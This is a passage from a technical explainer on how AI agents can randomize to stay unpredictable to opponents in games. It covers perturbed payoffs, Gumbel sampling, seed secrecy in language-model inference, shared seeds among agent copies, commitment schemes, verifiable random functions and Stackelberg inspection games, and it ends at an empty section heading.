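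Suppose the agent instead has a secret number between 0 and 999,999, and plays heads if the number is even. Learning whether the number is in the upper or lower half of the range doesn't help the predictor, because each half contains as many even numbers as odd ones. The table shows what the predictor earns per round from the coins alone.

| What the predictor learns | Agent with a private bonus | Agent with a secret number |
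|---|---|---|
| Only the probabilities | 0.024 | 0 |
| Upper or lower half, in one round out of five | 0.215 | 0 |
| Upper or lower half, in every round | 0.976 | 0 |
| The exact amount or number | 1 | 1 |

A private bonus influences the agent through its size, so a rough estimate of it is almost as useful to the predictor as the exact amount. The agent can use a secret number that doesn't affect payoffs in any way it likes, including ways that make a rough estimate worthless. For example, it can act on whether the number is odd or even, which a rough estimate wouldn't reveal, though the last digit would. The secret number is therefore easier to protect, but the private bonus gives the agent a reason to act.

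### Adding noise to the scores

Computer scientists use private payoff disturbances in algorithms that learn from repeated decisions. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the standard setting, in which an agent chooses one of k actions in each of n rounds and then sees the payoff, between 0 and 1, that each action would have given. The agent's regret is the average payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the agent's own average payoff.

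Any deterministic algorithm can fail badly, including the natural method of following the leader, which means choosing whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. An adversary who knows the algorithm can set the payoff to 0 for the action it is about to choose and to 1 for every other action. The algorithm then gets 0 in every round, while some fixed action would have gotten 1 in at least half of them. Its average regret per round is therefore at least one half, no matter how many rounds it plays. The same argument applies to a randomizing agent if the adversary can foresee its draws.

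Follow-the-perturbed-leader fixes this by adding noise. Before the first round, the agent takes a coin that lands heads with a small probability ε and, for each action, flips it until the first head. It credits the action with one imaginary win for each tail. In each round, it picks the action with the highest total of real and imaginary payoffs.

To see why this works, imagine an agent that could include the current round's payoffs in the totals before choosing. It would do at least as well as the best fixed action. A real agent can't look ahead, but the noise usually puts one action so far in front that a single round can't change the leader. The real agent then makes the same choice as the imaginary one at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time. More noise makes the choice more stable but also makes the agent slower to learn. With the best value of ε, the expected regret is at most

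2√((1 + ln k)/n).

For two actions and ten thousand rounds, the best ε is about 0.013, so each action starts with about 76 imaginary wins on average. The expected regret is then at most 0.026 per round. In matching pennies, either always playing heads or always playing tails would have won at least half of the rounds, so the agent wins at least 47.4% of them on average.

In this version, the agent draws its noise only once. That is enough if the payoffs don't depend on its earlier choices, but a predictor that observes those choices can exploit it. Each choice reveals which action had the higher total, which narrows the possible difference between the two amounts of noise. Eventually the predictor can often tell which action comes next. Drawing new noise each round prevents this, just as a new bonus does in Harsanyi's model.

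### The same idea inside a language model

Another popular learning algorithm turns past payoffs into probabilities with softmax, the formula that language models use to turn scores into token probabilities. Hartline notes that this algorithm is equivalent to a perturbed leader whose noise follows the Gumbel distribution. To generate Gumbel noise, take a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln u). If each action a has a score s(a), and the agent adds independent Gumbel noise to every score and picks the highest, it will choose a with probability

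e^s(a) / Σ e^s(a′), summed over all actions a′.

One way to see this is to imagine a race in which each action has a random arrival time. If action a arrives at a rate of e^s(a), so that a higher score means an earlier arrival on average, its chance of coming first is its share of the total rate, which is the softmax formula. Taking minus the logarithm of each arrival time gives the action's score plus Gumbel noise, and the earliest arrival becomes the highest number.

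Suppose a language model playing matching pennies gives the letter H a score 1.1 higher than T. At temperature 1, softmax gives H a probability of 0.75. The system could instead add Gumbel noise to both scores and take the higher total, and H would still win 75% of the time. An outsider couldn't tell from the outputs which method it used. Ordinary sampling is therefore equivalent to giving the model a small private bonus for each token, redrawn every time.

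Economists have long modelled human choices this way. In discrete choice theory, a person picks the option with the highest utility, but the researcher can't see part of that utility and so can predict only how often people choose each option. *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems* (2025) applies classical results from this theory to learning algorithms. For a wide class of noise distributions, an agent can get the same choice probabilities that noisy payoffs would produce by choosing the probabilities that maximize its expected payoff minus a suitable penalty for lopsidedness. *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing* (Abernethy, Lee and colleagues, 2014) treats both methods as ways to smooth the same decision rule.

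The penalty method produces only a list of probabilities, and the agent still has to draw an action from it. Adding noise to the payoffs moves the random step earlier. Either way, a predictor who knows the random numbers knows the action, so the two methods protect the agent equally well.

### The risk of being found out

Harsanyi's bonuses are arbitrary, as nothing in matching pennies explains why anyone would care about heads. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (2004), Reny and Robson use more relevant private information. A player's type is the probability it assigns to the opponent finding out its mixed strategy before the opponent chooses. The opponent would learn the strategy's probabilities but not the draw, just as in mixed-strategy simulation.

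Pick-a-Hand shows how this changes the agent's incentives. The agent hides one coin in its left hand with probability y and otherwise two in its right. Let t be the probability that the predictor has found out y. If it has, it picks the better hand and wins the larger of y and 2(1 − y). If it hasn't, it picks left two times in three, and the agent loses 2/3 of a coin on average whatever y is. The agent's expected loss is

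(1 − t) × 2/3 + t × max(y, 2(1 − y)).

When t is zero, every y is equally good, which is the indifference objection again. For any positive t, however small, only y = 2/3 minimizes the loss, so the agent has a reason of its own to randomize in exactly the right proportions. That reason may be weak. When t is 1%, the agent loses only 1/300 of a coin more by always using the left hand.

A larger t also makes the agent's mix less sensitive to small errors in its beliefs about the predictor. In the previous section, a Bayesian agent who thought the predictor would pick left with probability 0.6 did best to use its left hand every time. If the agent also thinks the chance t that the predictor has found out its probabilities is above one in six, the two-to-one mix becomes its best strategy. If t is 10%, the agent should keep to that mix as long as it expects an uninformed predictor to pick left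 between 63% and 74% of the time.

Being found out can help an agent. Suppose two agents must settle on one of two data formats, A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. In the mixed equilibrium, each chooses A with probability 1/3. An agent whose choice is found out benefits because the other agent will match it, and it gains more if it has chosen A. An agent with a high t therefore strictly prefers A, and one with a low t prefers B. If the types are spread evenly between 0 and 3%, agents above about 2% choose A and the rest choose B. About a third of the agents then choose A without anyone randomizing, which is close to the original mix.

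Reny and Robson prove that this approach works for almost all two-player games. Any regular equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of the game with these types, in which almost every type has a strictly best strategy. They interpret a player's mixed strategy as combining deliberate randomization with the opponent's uncertainty about which mix the player will use. In Pick-a-Hand, all the randomness is deliberate, because every type with a positive t uses the same mix. In the data format game, it all comes from uncertainty about the other agent's type, as in Harsanyi's theory. Other games can involve both.

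An agent still needs to randomize deliberately when best replies among the actions in the equilibrium mix form a cycle. In Pick-a-Hand, if the agent hides a coin on the left, the predictor should pick left. The agent should then switch to the right, the predictor should follow, and the agent should go back to the left. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors have cycles too. In the data format game, the best reply to A is A, so the chain of best replies stops there. Reny and Robson show that whenever there is a cycle, a player's randomization can't come entirely from the opponent's uncertainty about the player's type.

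Their theory fits AI agents well, since an agent often has good reason to suspect that someone has run a copy of it. But the theory assumes that only the agent's mixed strategy can leak, not the action drawn from it. If a predictor knows the drawn action, the agent has no such reason to randomize.

### Poker and Fog of War chess

Some games give players private information. In Texas hold'em poker, each player has two cards the others can't see. Once the five shared cards are on the table, a player could be holding any of 1,081 pairs. A fixed rule such as "bluff with these weak hands and fold those" therefore looks random to an opponent who knows the whole rule but can't see the cards.

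Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, measured how well such rules can do in endgames from real two-player poker. For each endgame, they computed the deterministic strategy that guarantees the most against the best possible opponent and compared its guarantee with the value of the game, which a player can secure with unlimited randomizing. The deterministic strategy secured at least 98.26% of the value in every endgame they tested. They call the shortfall the price of determinism.

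The cards serve as a secret signal, but they also affect the payoffs, so they avoid the problem Barton describes. A player with a strong hand has a reason to bet, and a bluff can be more likely to work with one weak hand than with another, because a card in one player's hand can't be in the other's. The result covers only small endgames, though, and Farina and Sandholm say it is a long-standing open question how much randomness optimal poker requires.

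Fog of War chess is a variant in which players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Both sides start from the same known position, so all the hidden information comes from the players' own moves and none from chance. If a player follows a pure strategy and the opponent knows it, the opponent can work out where every hidden piece is. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, point out that the opponent would then essentially be playing regular chess, while the player would still see only part of the board.

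Their program Obscuro, the first to play this game at a superhuman level, therefore randomizes. It won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player. In one common opening, White can win almost a full pawn on average by mixing two moves. It usually brings out a knight to put pressure on a pawn, but occasionally moves its queen to attack the king along a diagonal. Black could prepare for either move if it knew which was coming, but no single reply answers both threats. Obscuro also varies its first move. Over 10,000 games as White, it opened with the queen's pawn 66% of the time and the c-pawn 30% of the time.

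Obscuro randomizes less than its computed strategy would. It chooses among its three most probable moves at most, and it plays the single most probable one if it can't confirm that its strategy is safe. Zhang and Sandholm also call this purification, but in a sense that goes back to *Strategy Purification*, by Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, where it means turning an approximately computed mix into a deterministic strategy, with no private signal involved. In a thousand-game match, Obscuro scored 70.2% against a version of itself without these limits. A likely reason is that the search has to stop early, which leaves some moves in the mix only because of passing fluctuations in the calculation. Neither version was trying to learn the other's strategy, so the match shows the harm from mixing in bad moves but doesn't measure the risk of being predictable.

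Many AI agents will fall between these two games. An agent that negotiates for a client might know the most the client will pay, which affects its payoffs and is hidden from the other side. Like a poker player, it can follow fixed rules and still be hard to predict. An agent that picks dates for surprise inspections may have no such information. If others can copy everything it knows, it has to pick the dates at random to be unpredictable.

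## How random does the source have to be, and who can see it?

An agent that picks inspection dates at random can get its random numbers from a physical source or a pseudorandom generator. A physical source, such as electrical noise in a chip, produces bits that don't exist until the chip measures them. A pseudorandom generator computes its output from a seed, a short number that can supply millions of draws. Anyone who has the seed can compute every draw in advance, though the output looks random to everyone else. The cryptographer Oded Goldreich, quoted in *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026), calls randomness "subjective to the observer".

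A predictor that runs a copy of the agent learns only the agent's probabilities if the copy makes its own measurement or has a different seed. If the copy has the agent's seed, it makes the same draw as the agent, so exposing the seed turns mixed-strategy simulation into pure-strategy simulation. The table shows how much the predictor can earn per round in a long game of matching pennies.

| Source of the agent's draws | Predictor with limited computing power | Predictor with unlimited computing power |
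|---|---|---|
| Physical bits, measured at the last moment | 0 | 0 |
| Generator with a secret 128-bit seed | Almost 0, if one-way functions exist | Almost 1 |
| Generator with an exposed seed | 1 | 1 |

Physical bits lose their advantage if the agent stores them. If an agent measures a thousand bits on Monday and uses them on Friday, anyone who copies its memory on Wednesday has the bits too.

### One secret bit per round

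In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) worked out how many random bits a player needs. Their predictor has unlimited computing power and knows the player's program but not its random bits.

Suppose the agent has b secret bits and plays n rounds. The predictor lists all 2^b strategies the agent might be using. In each round, it bets on the move that most of the remaining strategies would produce. It then sees the agent's move and crosses out the strategies that would have produced a different one.

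If a fraction p of the candidates agree on the likelier side, the predictor wins 2p − 1 on average. It also learns something about the secret, on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. When p is 1/2, it wins nothing on average but learns a whole bit. When p is 1, it learns nothing but wins the full stake. In between it does better still, so for every p from 1/2 to 1,

(2p − 1) + H(p) ≥ 1.

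Over n rounds, the predictor's winnings and the bits it learns therefore add up to at least n on average. The agent has only b secret bits, so the predictor can learn at most b and wins at least n − b on average.

This is a serious problem for an agent with a poor seed, such as the time of day at which it started, in seconds. That seed has only 86,400 possible values, or 16.4 bits. An ordinary computer can check them all, and over a thousand rounds the predictor wins at least 983 on average.

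Budinich and Fortnow also show that the bound is tight. Suppose two players each have 90 random bits for 100 rounds. They can play at random for 90 rounds, and then one can always play heads while the other alternates between heads and tails. Either could win all of the last ten rounds by changing strategy, but that would raise its average payoff by only 0.1 per round. In general, a game of n rounds has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than γ per round by changing strategy, if and only if both players have at least (1 − γ)n random bits.

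Even an endless game needs only finitely many random bits if later rounds count less. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, 917 bits are enough for an equilibrium in which neither player can gain more than 0.01 in total by changing strategy.

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the result to every two-player zero-sum game. They measure randomness by entropy, which is H(p) for a choice between two actions. If all of a player's equilibrium strategies for one round have entropy of at least β, its strategy in any equilibrium of the n-round game has entropy of at least nβ. In Pick-a-Hand, the hider uses the left hand two times in three, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits, so a thousand rounds require at least 918 bits. If a player's entropy falls short of nβ by a fixed fraction, an opponent with unlimited computing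 power can beat the value of the game by a constant amount per round.

### Why a short seed can be enough

Against an agent with a 128-bit seed, the same method would win at least 999,872 of the stakes in a million rounds. But the predictor would have to consider 2^128 seeds, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. The method would therefore be practical only if some shortcut could replace the search.

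The answer depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose an efficient algorithm is given such a function's output for a random n-bit input. For every c, its chance of finding an input with that output is below 1/n^c once n is large enough. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Two theorems connect these functions to random choice. In 1982, Andrew Yao proved that a generator's output passes every efficient test for randomness if and only if no efficient algorithm can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance. In 1999, Johan Håstad and colleagues proved that such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. If one-way functions exist, a seed of n^δ bits is enough to produce n bits of output, for any δ > 0. With δ = 1/2, a thousand-bit seed would cover a million rounds that use one bit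 each.

Budinich and Fortnow use these results to show that a secret seed protects the agent. If an efficient predictor could win noticeably more than half the rounds against the generator, it could also be used to tell the generator's output from truly random bits, since it would win only half the time against those. But by definition, no efficient test can reliably tell a good generator's output from truly random bits.

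By their theorem for efficient players, one-way functions exist if and only if, for every positive δ and k and all large enough n, there is an equilibrium in which each player uses only n^δ random bits and can gain at most n^−k per round by deviating. The theorem concerns what happens as n grows, so a developer can't use it to determine whether 128 bits are enough for a particular generator.

Short seeds would be unsafe without one-way functions, whose existence Hubáček and colleagues call the major open problem of cryptography. They show that if no such functions exist, an efficient predictor could watch the agent's moves, learn enough about its random string to foresee a later move, and play the best response. This applies to any two-player zero-sum game in which neither player has a pure strategy that is always at least as good as the rest, if the agent's supply of random bits grows more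 slowly than the number of rounds. The guaranteed gain may be small, since the proof only ensures an advantage in one round. Hubáček and colleagues left open whether the predictor could efficiently win a constant amount per round.

An agent can manage with an even shorter seed if it has more computing time than its opponent. Budinich and Fortnow give one player a number of random bits proportional to log n, few enough that an opponent with sufficient time could try every seed. The approximate equilibrium still holds because they cap the opponent's running time at a fixed power of n. The result assumes that one-way functions exist and that some problem solvable in exponential time cannot be solved much faster, even with circuits designed for each input size. A developer who relies on a short seed is therefore assuming a limit on the predictor's computing power.

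### A game that needs only one coin

Outside zero-sum games, agents may need very little randomness. Hubáček and colleagues add two actions, cooperate and punish, to matching pennies. If both agents cooperate, each gets 3. An agent that plays heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6, and an agent facing punishment gets at most −3.

Suppose the agents play 100 rounds. They cooperate for the first 99, then each tosses a coin to choose its move in a final round of ordinary matching pennies, where their average payoff is 0. If either one deviates early, the other punishes it until the end. An agent that deviates in round 99 gains 3, but its expected payoff in the last round falls from 0 to at most −3, so it gains nothing overall. Deviating earlier is worse. Each agent needs only one random bit, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or a million.

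This works in any game where every player has some one-round equilibrium that gives it more than the worst payoff the others can force on it. The others can then threaten to withhold the difference, which is zero in a zero-sum game. The threat may not be credible, though, because punishing a cooperator lowers the punisher's payoff by 3 as well. To make it credible, Hubáček and colleagues require two one-round equilibria with different payoffs for each player.

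### The tiny chance of guessing the seed

An agent with a secret seed is not quite in a Nash equilibrium. After a few hundred rounds, the predictor can guess a 128-bit seed at random and check whether it reproduces the agent's past moves. If it does, the predictor wins every remaining round. The guess has only a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, but trying it has no penalty and slightly raises the predictor's expected payoff, so ignoring the seed isn't a best response.

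*Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that disregards attempts to guess the seed. A player tries its current strategy and an alternative m times each, then compares the average payoffs. The strategies form a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every alternative, the alternative is at most negligibly more likely to come out ahead than behind. Because m can grow only as a fixed power of the security parameter, which sets the length of the seed, the player will almost certainly never guess the seed correctly during these trials.

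Strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in a game with perfect cryptography provably form a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real cryptography replaces it. In particular, players can replace random coin flips with pseudorandom ones. The theorem allows assumptions about the world, such as the hardness of a mathematical problem, but not about behaviour, such as most participants being honest. In a fixed game with bounded payoffs, a pseudo-Nash equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

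The definition also disregards rare events with very large payoffs. Psomas and colleagues compare an even chance of 0 or 2 with a gamble that pays 2^(2k) with probability 2^−k and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 2^k on average, but their ranking puts the even chance first because a player who samples both will almost never see the gamble pay. This is sensible for an agent playing for small stakes. A developer whose agent guards something very valuable may prefer to compare expected losses and lengthen the seed, since each extra bit halves the chance that someone guesses it.

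### Seeds and temperature in language models

In a language model, temperature controls how even the token probabilities are, while the seed determines which tokens the system draws from them. One sampling method in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, uses a hash function to scramble the seed into a number that looks random. That number supplies the Gumbel noise that, as in the previous section, decides which token has the highest total. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same input and seed always give the same sample, even at temperatures above zero. Anyone with the seed can therefore compute the noise.

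Some seeds are easy to guess. According to SGLang's documentation, its deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 unless the user supplies another. An operator who uses this mode with the default seed exposes it to anyone who reads the documentation.

A model's output can change between runs even at temperature zero, where nothing is drawn at random and the seed shouldn't matter. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, warns that results won't be fully deterministic at a temperature of 0.0.

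In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation mainly to batching. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order its chips add numbers in. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores when the server is busy. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick a different one, and the rest of the text can change too.

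The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

These accidental variations are a poor substitute for a coin flip. An agent that answers with a single letter will almost always give the same one, unless the two letters have nearly equal probabilities. Answers are more likely to vary after longer reasoning, but nobody has set the odds, and they could be as lopsided as 992 to 8.

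Determinism used to slow servers considerably. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a batch of work that normally took 26, and LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% for its two faster versions. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that requiring determinism for just one of eleven simultaneous requests cut the whole server's output by 56%. Their system generates text at normal speed, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes any tokens that don't match. In the same test, it came within 3% of normal speed.

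Among later systems, *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% more output than the batch-independent method, while *Vosti* (2026) points out that stable arithmetic doesn't guarantee repeatable results if the server's scheduler or memory supplies different inputs. Gond and colleagues suggested that the slowdown might explain why operators used deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. As the slowdown shrinks, more agents may use deterministic inference. That would help auditors replay an agent's decisions, but it would also help a predictor who obtains the seed.

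### Who can reproduce a draw

The company that runs the model is in the best position to predict the agent's random draws. It has the weights, the full prompt and the settings, and it can choose or record the seed. If inference is deterministic, it can replay any draw, and if it has the prompt beforehand, it can compute the draw before the agent acts.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get the seed that somebody else's agent will use. To reproduce that agent's draws, they need its seed, its prompt and closely matching software and hardware.

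A customer with paid access sees less. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed setting that gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs if every other setting stays the same. Microsoft also promises only a best effort at determinism. Customers can use the seed setting to repeat their own requests, but it doesn't show them which seed another customer's agent is using.

| Party | Can learn the probabilities | Can reproduce the draw |
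|---|---|---|
| Company running the model | Yes | Yes, with the seed and deterministic inference |
| Holder of open weights | Yes, with the prompt | Only with the seed and a matching system |
| Customer with paid access | Roughly, with the prompt and many runs | Usually not, for someone else's agent |

Customers may also be losing some of these controls. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has marked the seed setting as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes Anthropic as saying Sonnet 5 rejects any temperature other than the default. An operator who wants particular odds, or doesn't trust the company running the model, can have the agent get random numbers from a separate tool.

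### Copies that share a seed

If copies of an agent share a seed and receive the same prompt, deterministic inference gives them all the same draw. Suppose 100 copies play matching pennies against 100 different opponents. If they all move at once, each still faces even odds, but they all play the same side. If the opponents also all choose the same side, perhaps because they are copies of one program, the agents' owner either wins or loses all 100 games. With separate seeds, wins minus losses would typically be within about 10 of zero. If the copies move one after another and the opponents talk to each other, the first copy's move reveals the other 99 moves.

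Sharing a source of randomness can help when copies need to surprise an opponent together. In one game that Brice and colleagues analyse, a team of three and an opponent called the Devil each choose heads or tails at the same time. The team wins only if all four choices match. The Devil knows the team's strategy but can't see its dice, which is the paper's term for sources of randomness. If each member rolls a separate die, the team wins one time in eight. If all three see the same die, they can always make the same choice, and the team wins half the time.

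The interesting case is when each pair of members shares a die that the third member can't see. One pair could coordinate using its own die while the third member plays independently, which wins a quarter of the time. The team can do better. Each die shows a number between 0 and 1, and each member plays heads if both of the dice they can see show at least α. All three then play heads if every die shows at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. They all play tails if at least two dice show less than α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. The Devil will pick whichever is less likely, so the team makes them equal:

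(1 − α)³ = 3α² − 2α³, which simplifies to α³ − 3α + 1 = 0.

The solution is α ≈ 0.347, and the team wins about 27.8% of the time. Brice and colleagues prove that no strategy does better with these dice.

The minimax theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for a team without a die that all its members share. If the Devil had to announce its probabilities first, all three members could play its likelier side and win at least half the time without any dice. If the team's strategy is known instead, the team can guarantee winning only 1/8 of the time with separate dice, or 27.8% with dice shared by each pair. Copies of an agent that must coordinate against a predictor therefore benefit from shared randomness that the predictor can't see.

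Brice and colleagues note that a die the Devil can see is worthless to the team, because the team could do at least as well without it. It could work out which number gives the best expected payoff against a Devil who sees the roll, then always act as if the die had shown that number. For the same reason, a random seed is useless to an agent if its opponent can see it.

### A coin toss that both sides can check

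Sometimes an agent must keep a draw secret at first and later prove that it was honest. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent want to toss a coin to decide who pays a delivery fee. They communicate only by message, and neither trusts the other to toss it. They can proceed as follows:

1. The buyer's agent picks 0 or 1 at random, attaches a random string of 128 bits, and sends a hash of the two together.
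2. The seller's agent picks 0 or 1 at random and sends it openly.
3. The buyer's agent reveals its number and the string. The seller's agent hashes them and checks that the result matches the first message.
4. If the two numbers are equal, the buyer pays. Otherwise, the seller pays.

Cryptographers call the first message a commitment. It fixes the choice without showing it, unlike a commitment in game theory, which the other player sees. Psomas and colleagues list the two properties it needs, hiding and binding. Hiding means the seller's agent learns nothing about the number from the hash, so it can't adapt its reply. Without the random string, the seller's agent could hash 0 and 1 itself and see which one matched. Binding means the buyer's agent can't later find another number and string with the same hash. With both properties, the toss is fair if either agent picks at random, even if the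 other always picks 0.

The buyer's agent learns the result first and may stop replying if it has lost. The agents can deal with this by agreeing in advance that whoever fails to reply pays. A bigger threat is that the seller might be able to copy the memory of the buyer's agent after the first step. The copy would contain the number, so the seller would win every time.

An agent can commit to a whole series of draws in the same way. Suppose a tax agency's agent gives each taxpayer a 5% chance of an audit each year. It first publishes a hash of its seed, then reveals the seed years later so anyone can recompute the list of audits. This proves the agent followed the seed, but not that it chose the seed fairly. Before committing, it could try seeds until it found one that selected a particular critic three years running, which would take about 8,000 tries on average. The agency can prevent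 this by letting an outsider add a random number after the agent has committed, as the seller's agent does in the coin toss.

### Verifiable random functions

Revealing the seed lets others verify past draws, but it also lets them predict all future draws from that seed. The tax agency would have to wait until it had finished with a seed before anyone could check a single audit. Verifiable random functions, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced in 1999, solve this problem by letting the agency prove each draw without revealing the seed.

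The agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, such as a taxpayer's number and the year, it uses the secret key to compute an output and a short proof. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to check the output, and only one output for each input will pass. Until the agent releases an output's proof, the output looks random to everyone else, provided the underlying mathematical problem is hard.

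The agency could audit a taxpayer whenever the output falls in the lowest 5% of its range. Each year, it could then prove to each taxpayer that the draw was correct without revealing anything about next year's. The inputs would still need to include a random number that an outsider chose after the agency published its key. Otherwise, the agency could search for a key that produced the draws it wanted, as it could with a seed. The agency could then publish the probability of an audit and let anyone check the draws afterwards, while only someone with the secret key could predict them.

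## When does it pay to let others know the probabilities?

The tax agency in the previous section can gain by publishing its audit rate. In a zero-sum game, a player who announces the right probabilities neither gains nor loses. The agency can gain because its interests and the taxpayers' aren't completely opposed. Both are better off with an honest return than with a fraud the agency catches.

A party makes a commitment when it fixes a strategy, pure or mixed, that another party sees before choosing. Game theorists call the first party the leader and the second the follower. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, trace the idea to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied two competing companies, one of which sets its output before the other. In 1960 Thomas Schelling added that a commitment helps only if the leader can't reverse it and can reliably communicate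 it to the follower.

If others can read an AI agent's probabilities before they act, the agent is a leader in the game-theoretic sense, even if it didn't choose to be. It should choose its probabilities based on how the others will react to them.

### An inspection game

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used a small game in 2006 to show how much a leader can gain. The row player chooses Up or Down, and the column player chooses Left or Right. Suppose the row player is an AI agent that buys goods for a company and either skips inspecting a delivery (Up) or inspects it (Down). The column player is a supplier who ships poor goods (Left) or good ones (Right). In each pair of payoffs, the agent's comes first.

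| | Supplier ships poor goods | Supplier ships good goods |
|---|---|---|
| Agent skips the inspection | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Agent inspects | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

A good shipment is worth 2 more to the agent than a poor one, and inspecting always lowers the agent's payoff by 1. The supplier prefers to ship poor goods if the agent doesn't inspect and good ones if it does.

If both choose at the same time, the agent skips the inspection, because that gives it 1 more whatever the supplier ships. The supplier can work this out, so it ships low-quality goods and the agent gets 2. If the agent instead commits to inspecting every delivery, the supplier ships high-quality goods and the agent gets 3.

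The agent can do better still by inspecting only some deliveries. Suppose it skips the inspection with probability p. The supplier then expects p from poor goods and 1 − p from good ones, so it will ship good goods as long as p is below one half. The agent's expected payoff is

4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p,

which reaches 3.5 at p = 1/2. At that point the supplier is indifferent, and the figure of 3.5 assumes that it breaks the tie in the agent's favor. The agent hardly needs this assumption, since it can skip 49% of inspections, give the supplier a definite reason to ship good goods, and get 3.49.

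If the agent skips slightly more than half of inspections, the supplier switches to poor goods and the agent's payoff falls to about 1.5. The agent therefore has to know the supplier's payoffs fairly well. If the supplier earns 1.2 from uninspected poor goods, it will cheat once the agent skips more than 45% of inspections. A cautious agent could skip only 40%, which would give it a payoff of 3.4 and would still deter cheating if the supplier earned up to 1.5 from uninspected poor goods.

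### Influence and concealment

The agent's payoff rises from 2 to 3 because knowing the agent's strategy influences the supplier to ship good goods. It rises from 3 to 3.5 because the agent conceals the draw. The supplier knows that the agent inspects half of all deliveries but doesn't know which half, so the agent gets good goods every time and pays to inspect only half of the deliveries.

If the supplier could foresee the draws, it would ship poor goods whenever the agent was about to skip. The even mix would then earn the agent an average of 2.5, which is less than it gets by inspecting everything. Suppose the supplier foresees a fraction f of the draws and knows only the probabilities in the other rounds. For any p up to one half, the agent gets

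(1 − f)(3 + p) + f(3 − p) = 3 + p(1 − 2f).

The agent should therefore inspect half the time if f is below 1/2 and every time if f is above it.

The games from earlier sections differ in how much the agent gains from influence and from concealment. The table gives the agent's expected payoff in each game.

| Game | Both choose at once | Agent commits to one action | Agent commits to the best mix |
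|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Pick-a-Hand, with the agent hiding | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Data formats | 2, 1 or 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Inspection | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |

In matching pennies and Pick-a-Hand, the agent can't usefully influence the predictor, and randomizing only prevents a loss. In the data format game, where two agents want to choose the same format, an agent that announces format A gets its favorite outcome and has no reason to hide its choice. In the inspection game, the agent can gain both from influencing the predictor and from keeping its action unpredictable, so it should let the supplier run copies of it, as long as the copies don't share its random seed.

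### Why a leader does at least as well as in equilibrium

Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved in 2010 that, in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves. This assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a short argument for the result. The leader can always commit to the mix it would have used in the equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium actions are all best responses to that mix, and the follower picks whichever best response suits the leader most, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. It may get more by committing to a different mix.

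The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which the players act on related private signals. For example, a mediator might privately recommend an action to each player. Each recommendation to the follower implies probabilities for the leader's actions, and the recommended action is a best response to those probabilities. The leader can commit to the probabilities that go with whichever recommendation gives it the highest expected payoff. It then gets at least the average over all the recommendations, which is its payoff in the correlated equilibrium.

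The leader must be able to commit to a mix of actions. A player that can commit only to a single action does worse in matching pennies than one that makes no commitment. The assumption about ties usually matters little, because the leader can shift its probabilities slightly, as the agent did by skipping 49% of inspections. But this doesn't help if two actions always give the follower the same payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

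*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. In the inspection game, the agent could skip a fraction p of inspections, with p above one half, and pay the supplier to ship good goods anyway. The payments would have to average 2p − 1 to offset what the supplier could gain by cheating. That would leave the agent with 3 + p − (2p − 1) = 4 − p, which is less than the 3.5 it can get without payments, so the payments aren't worth making in this game.

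### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

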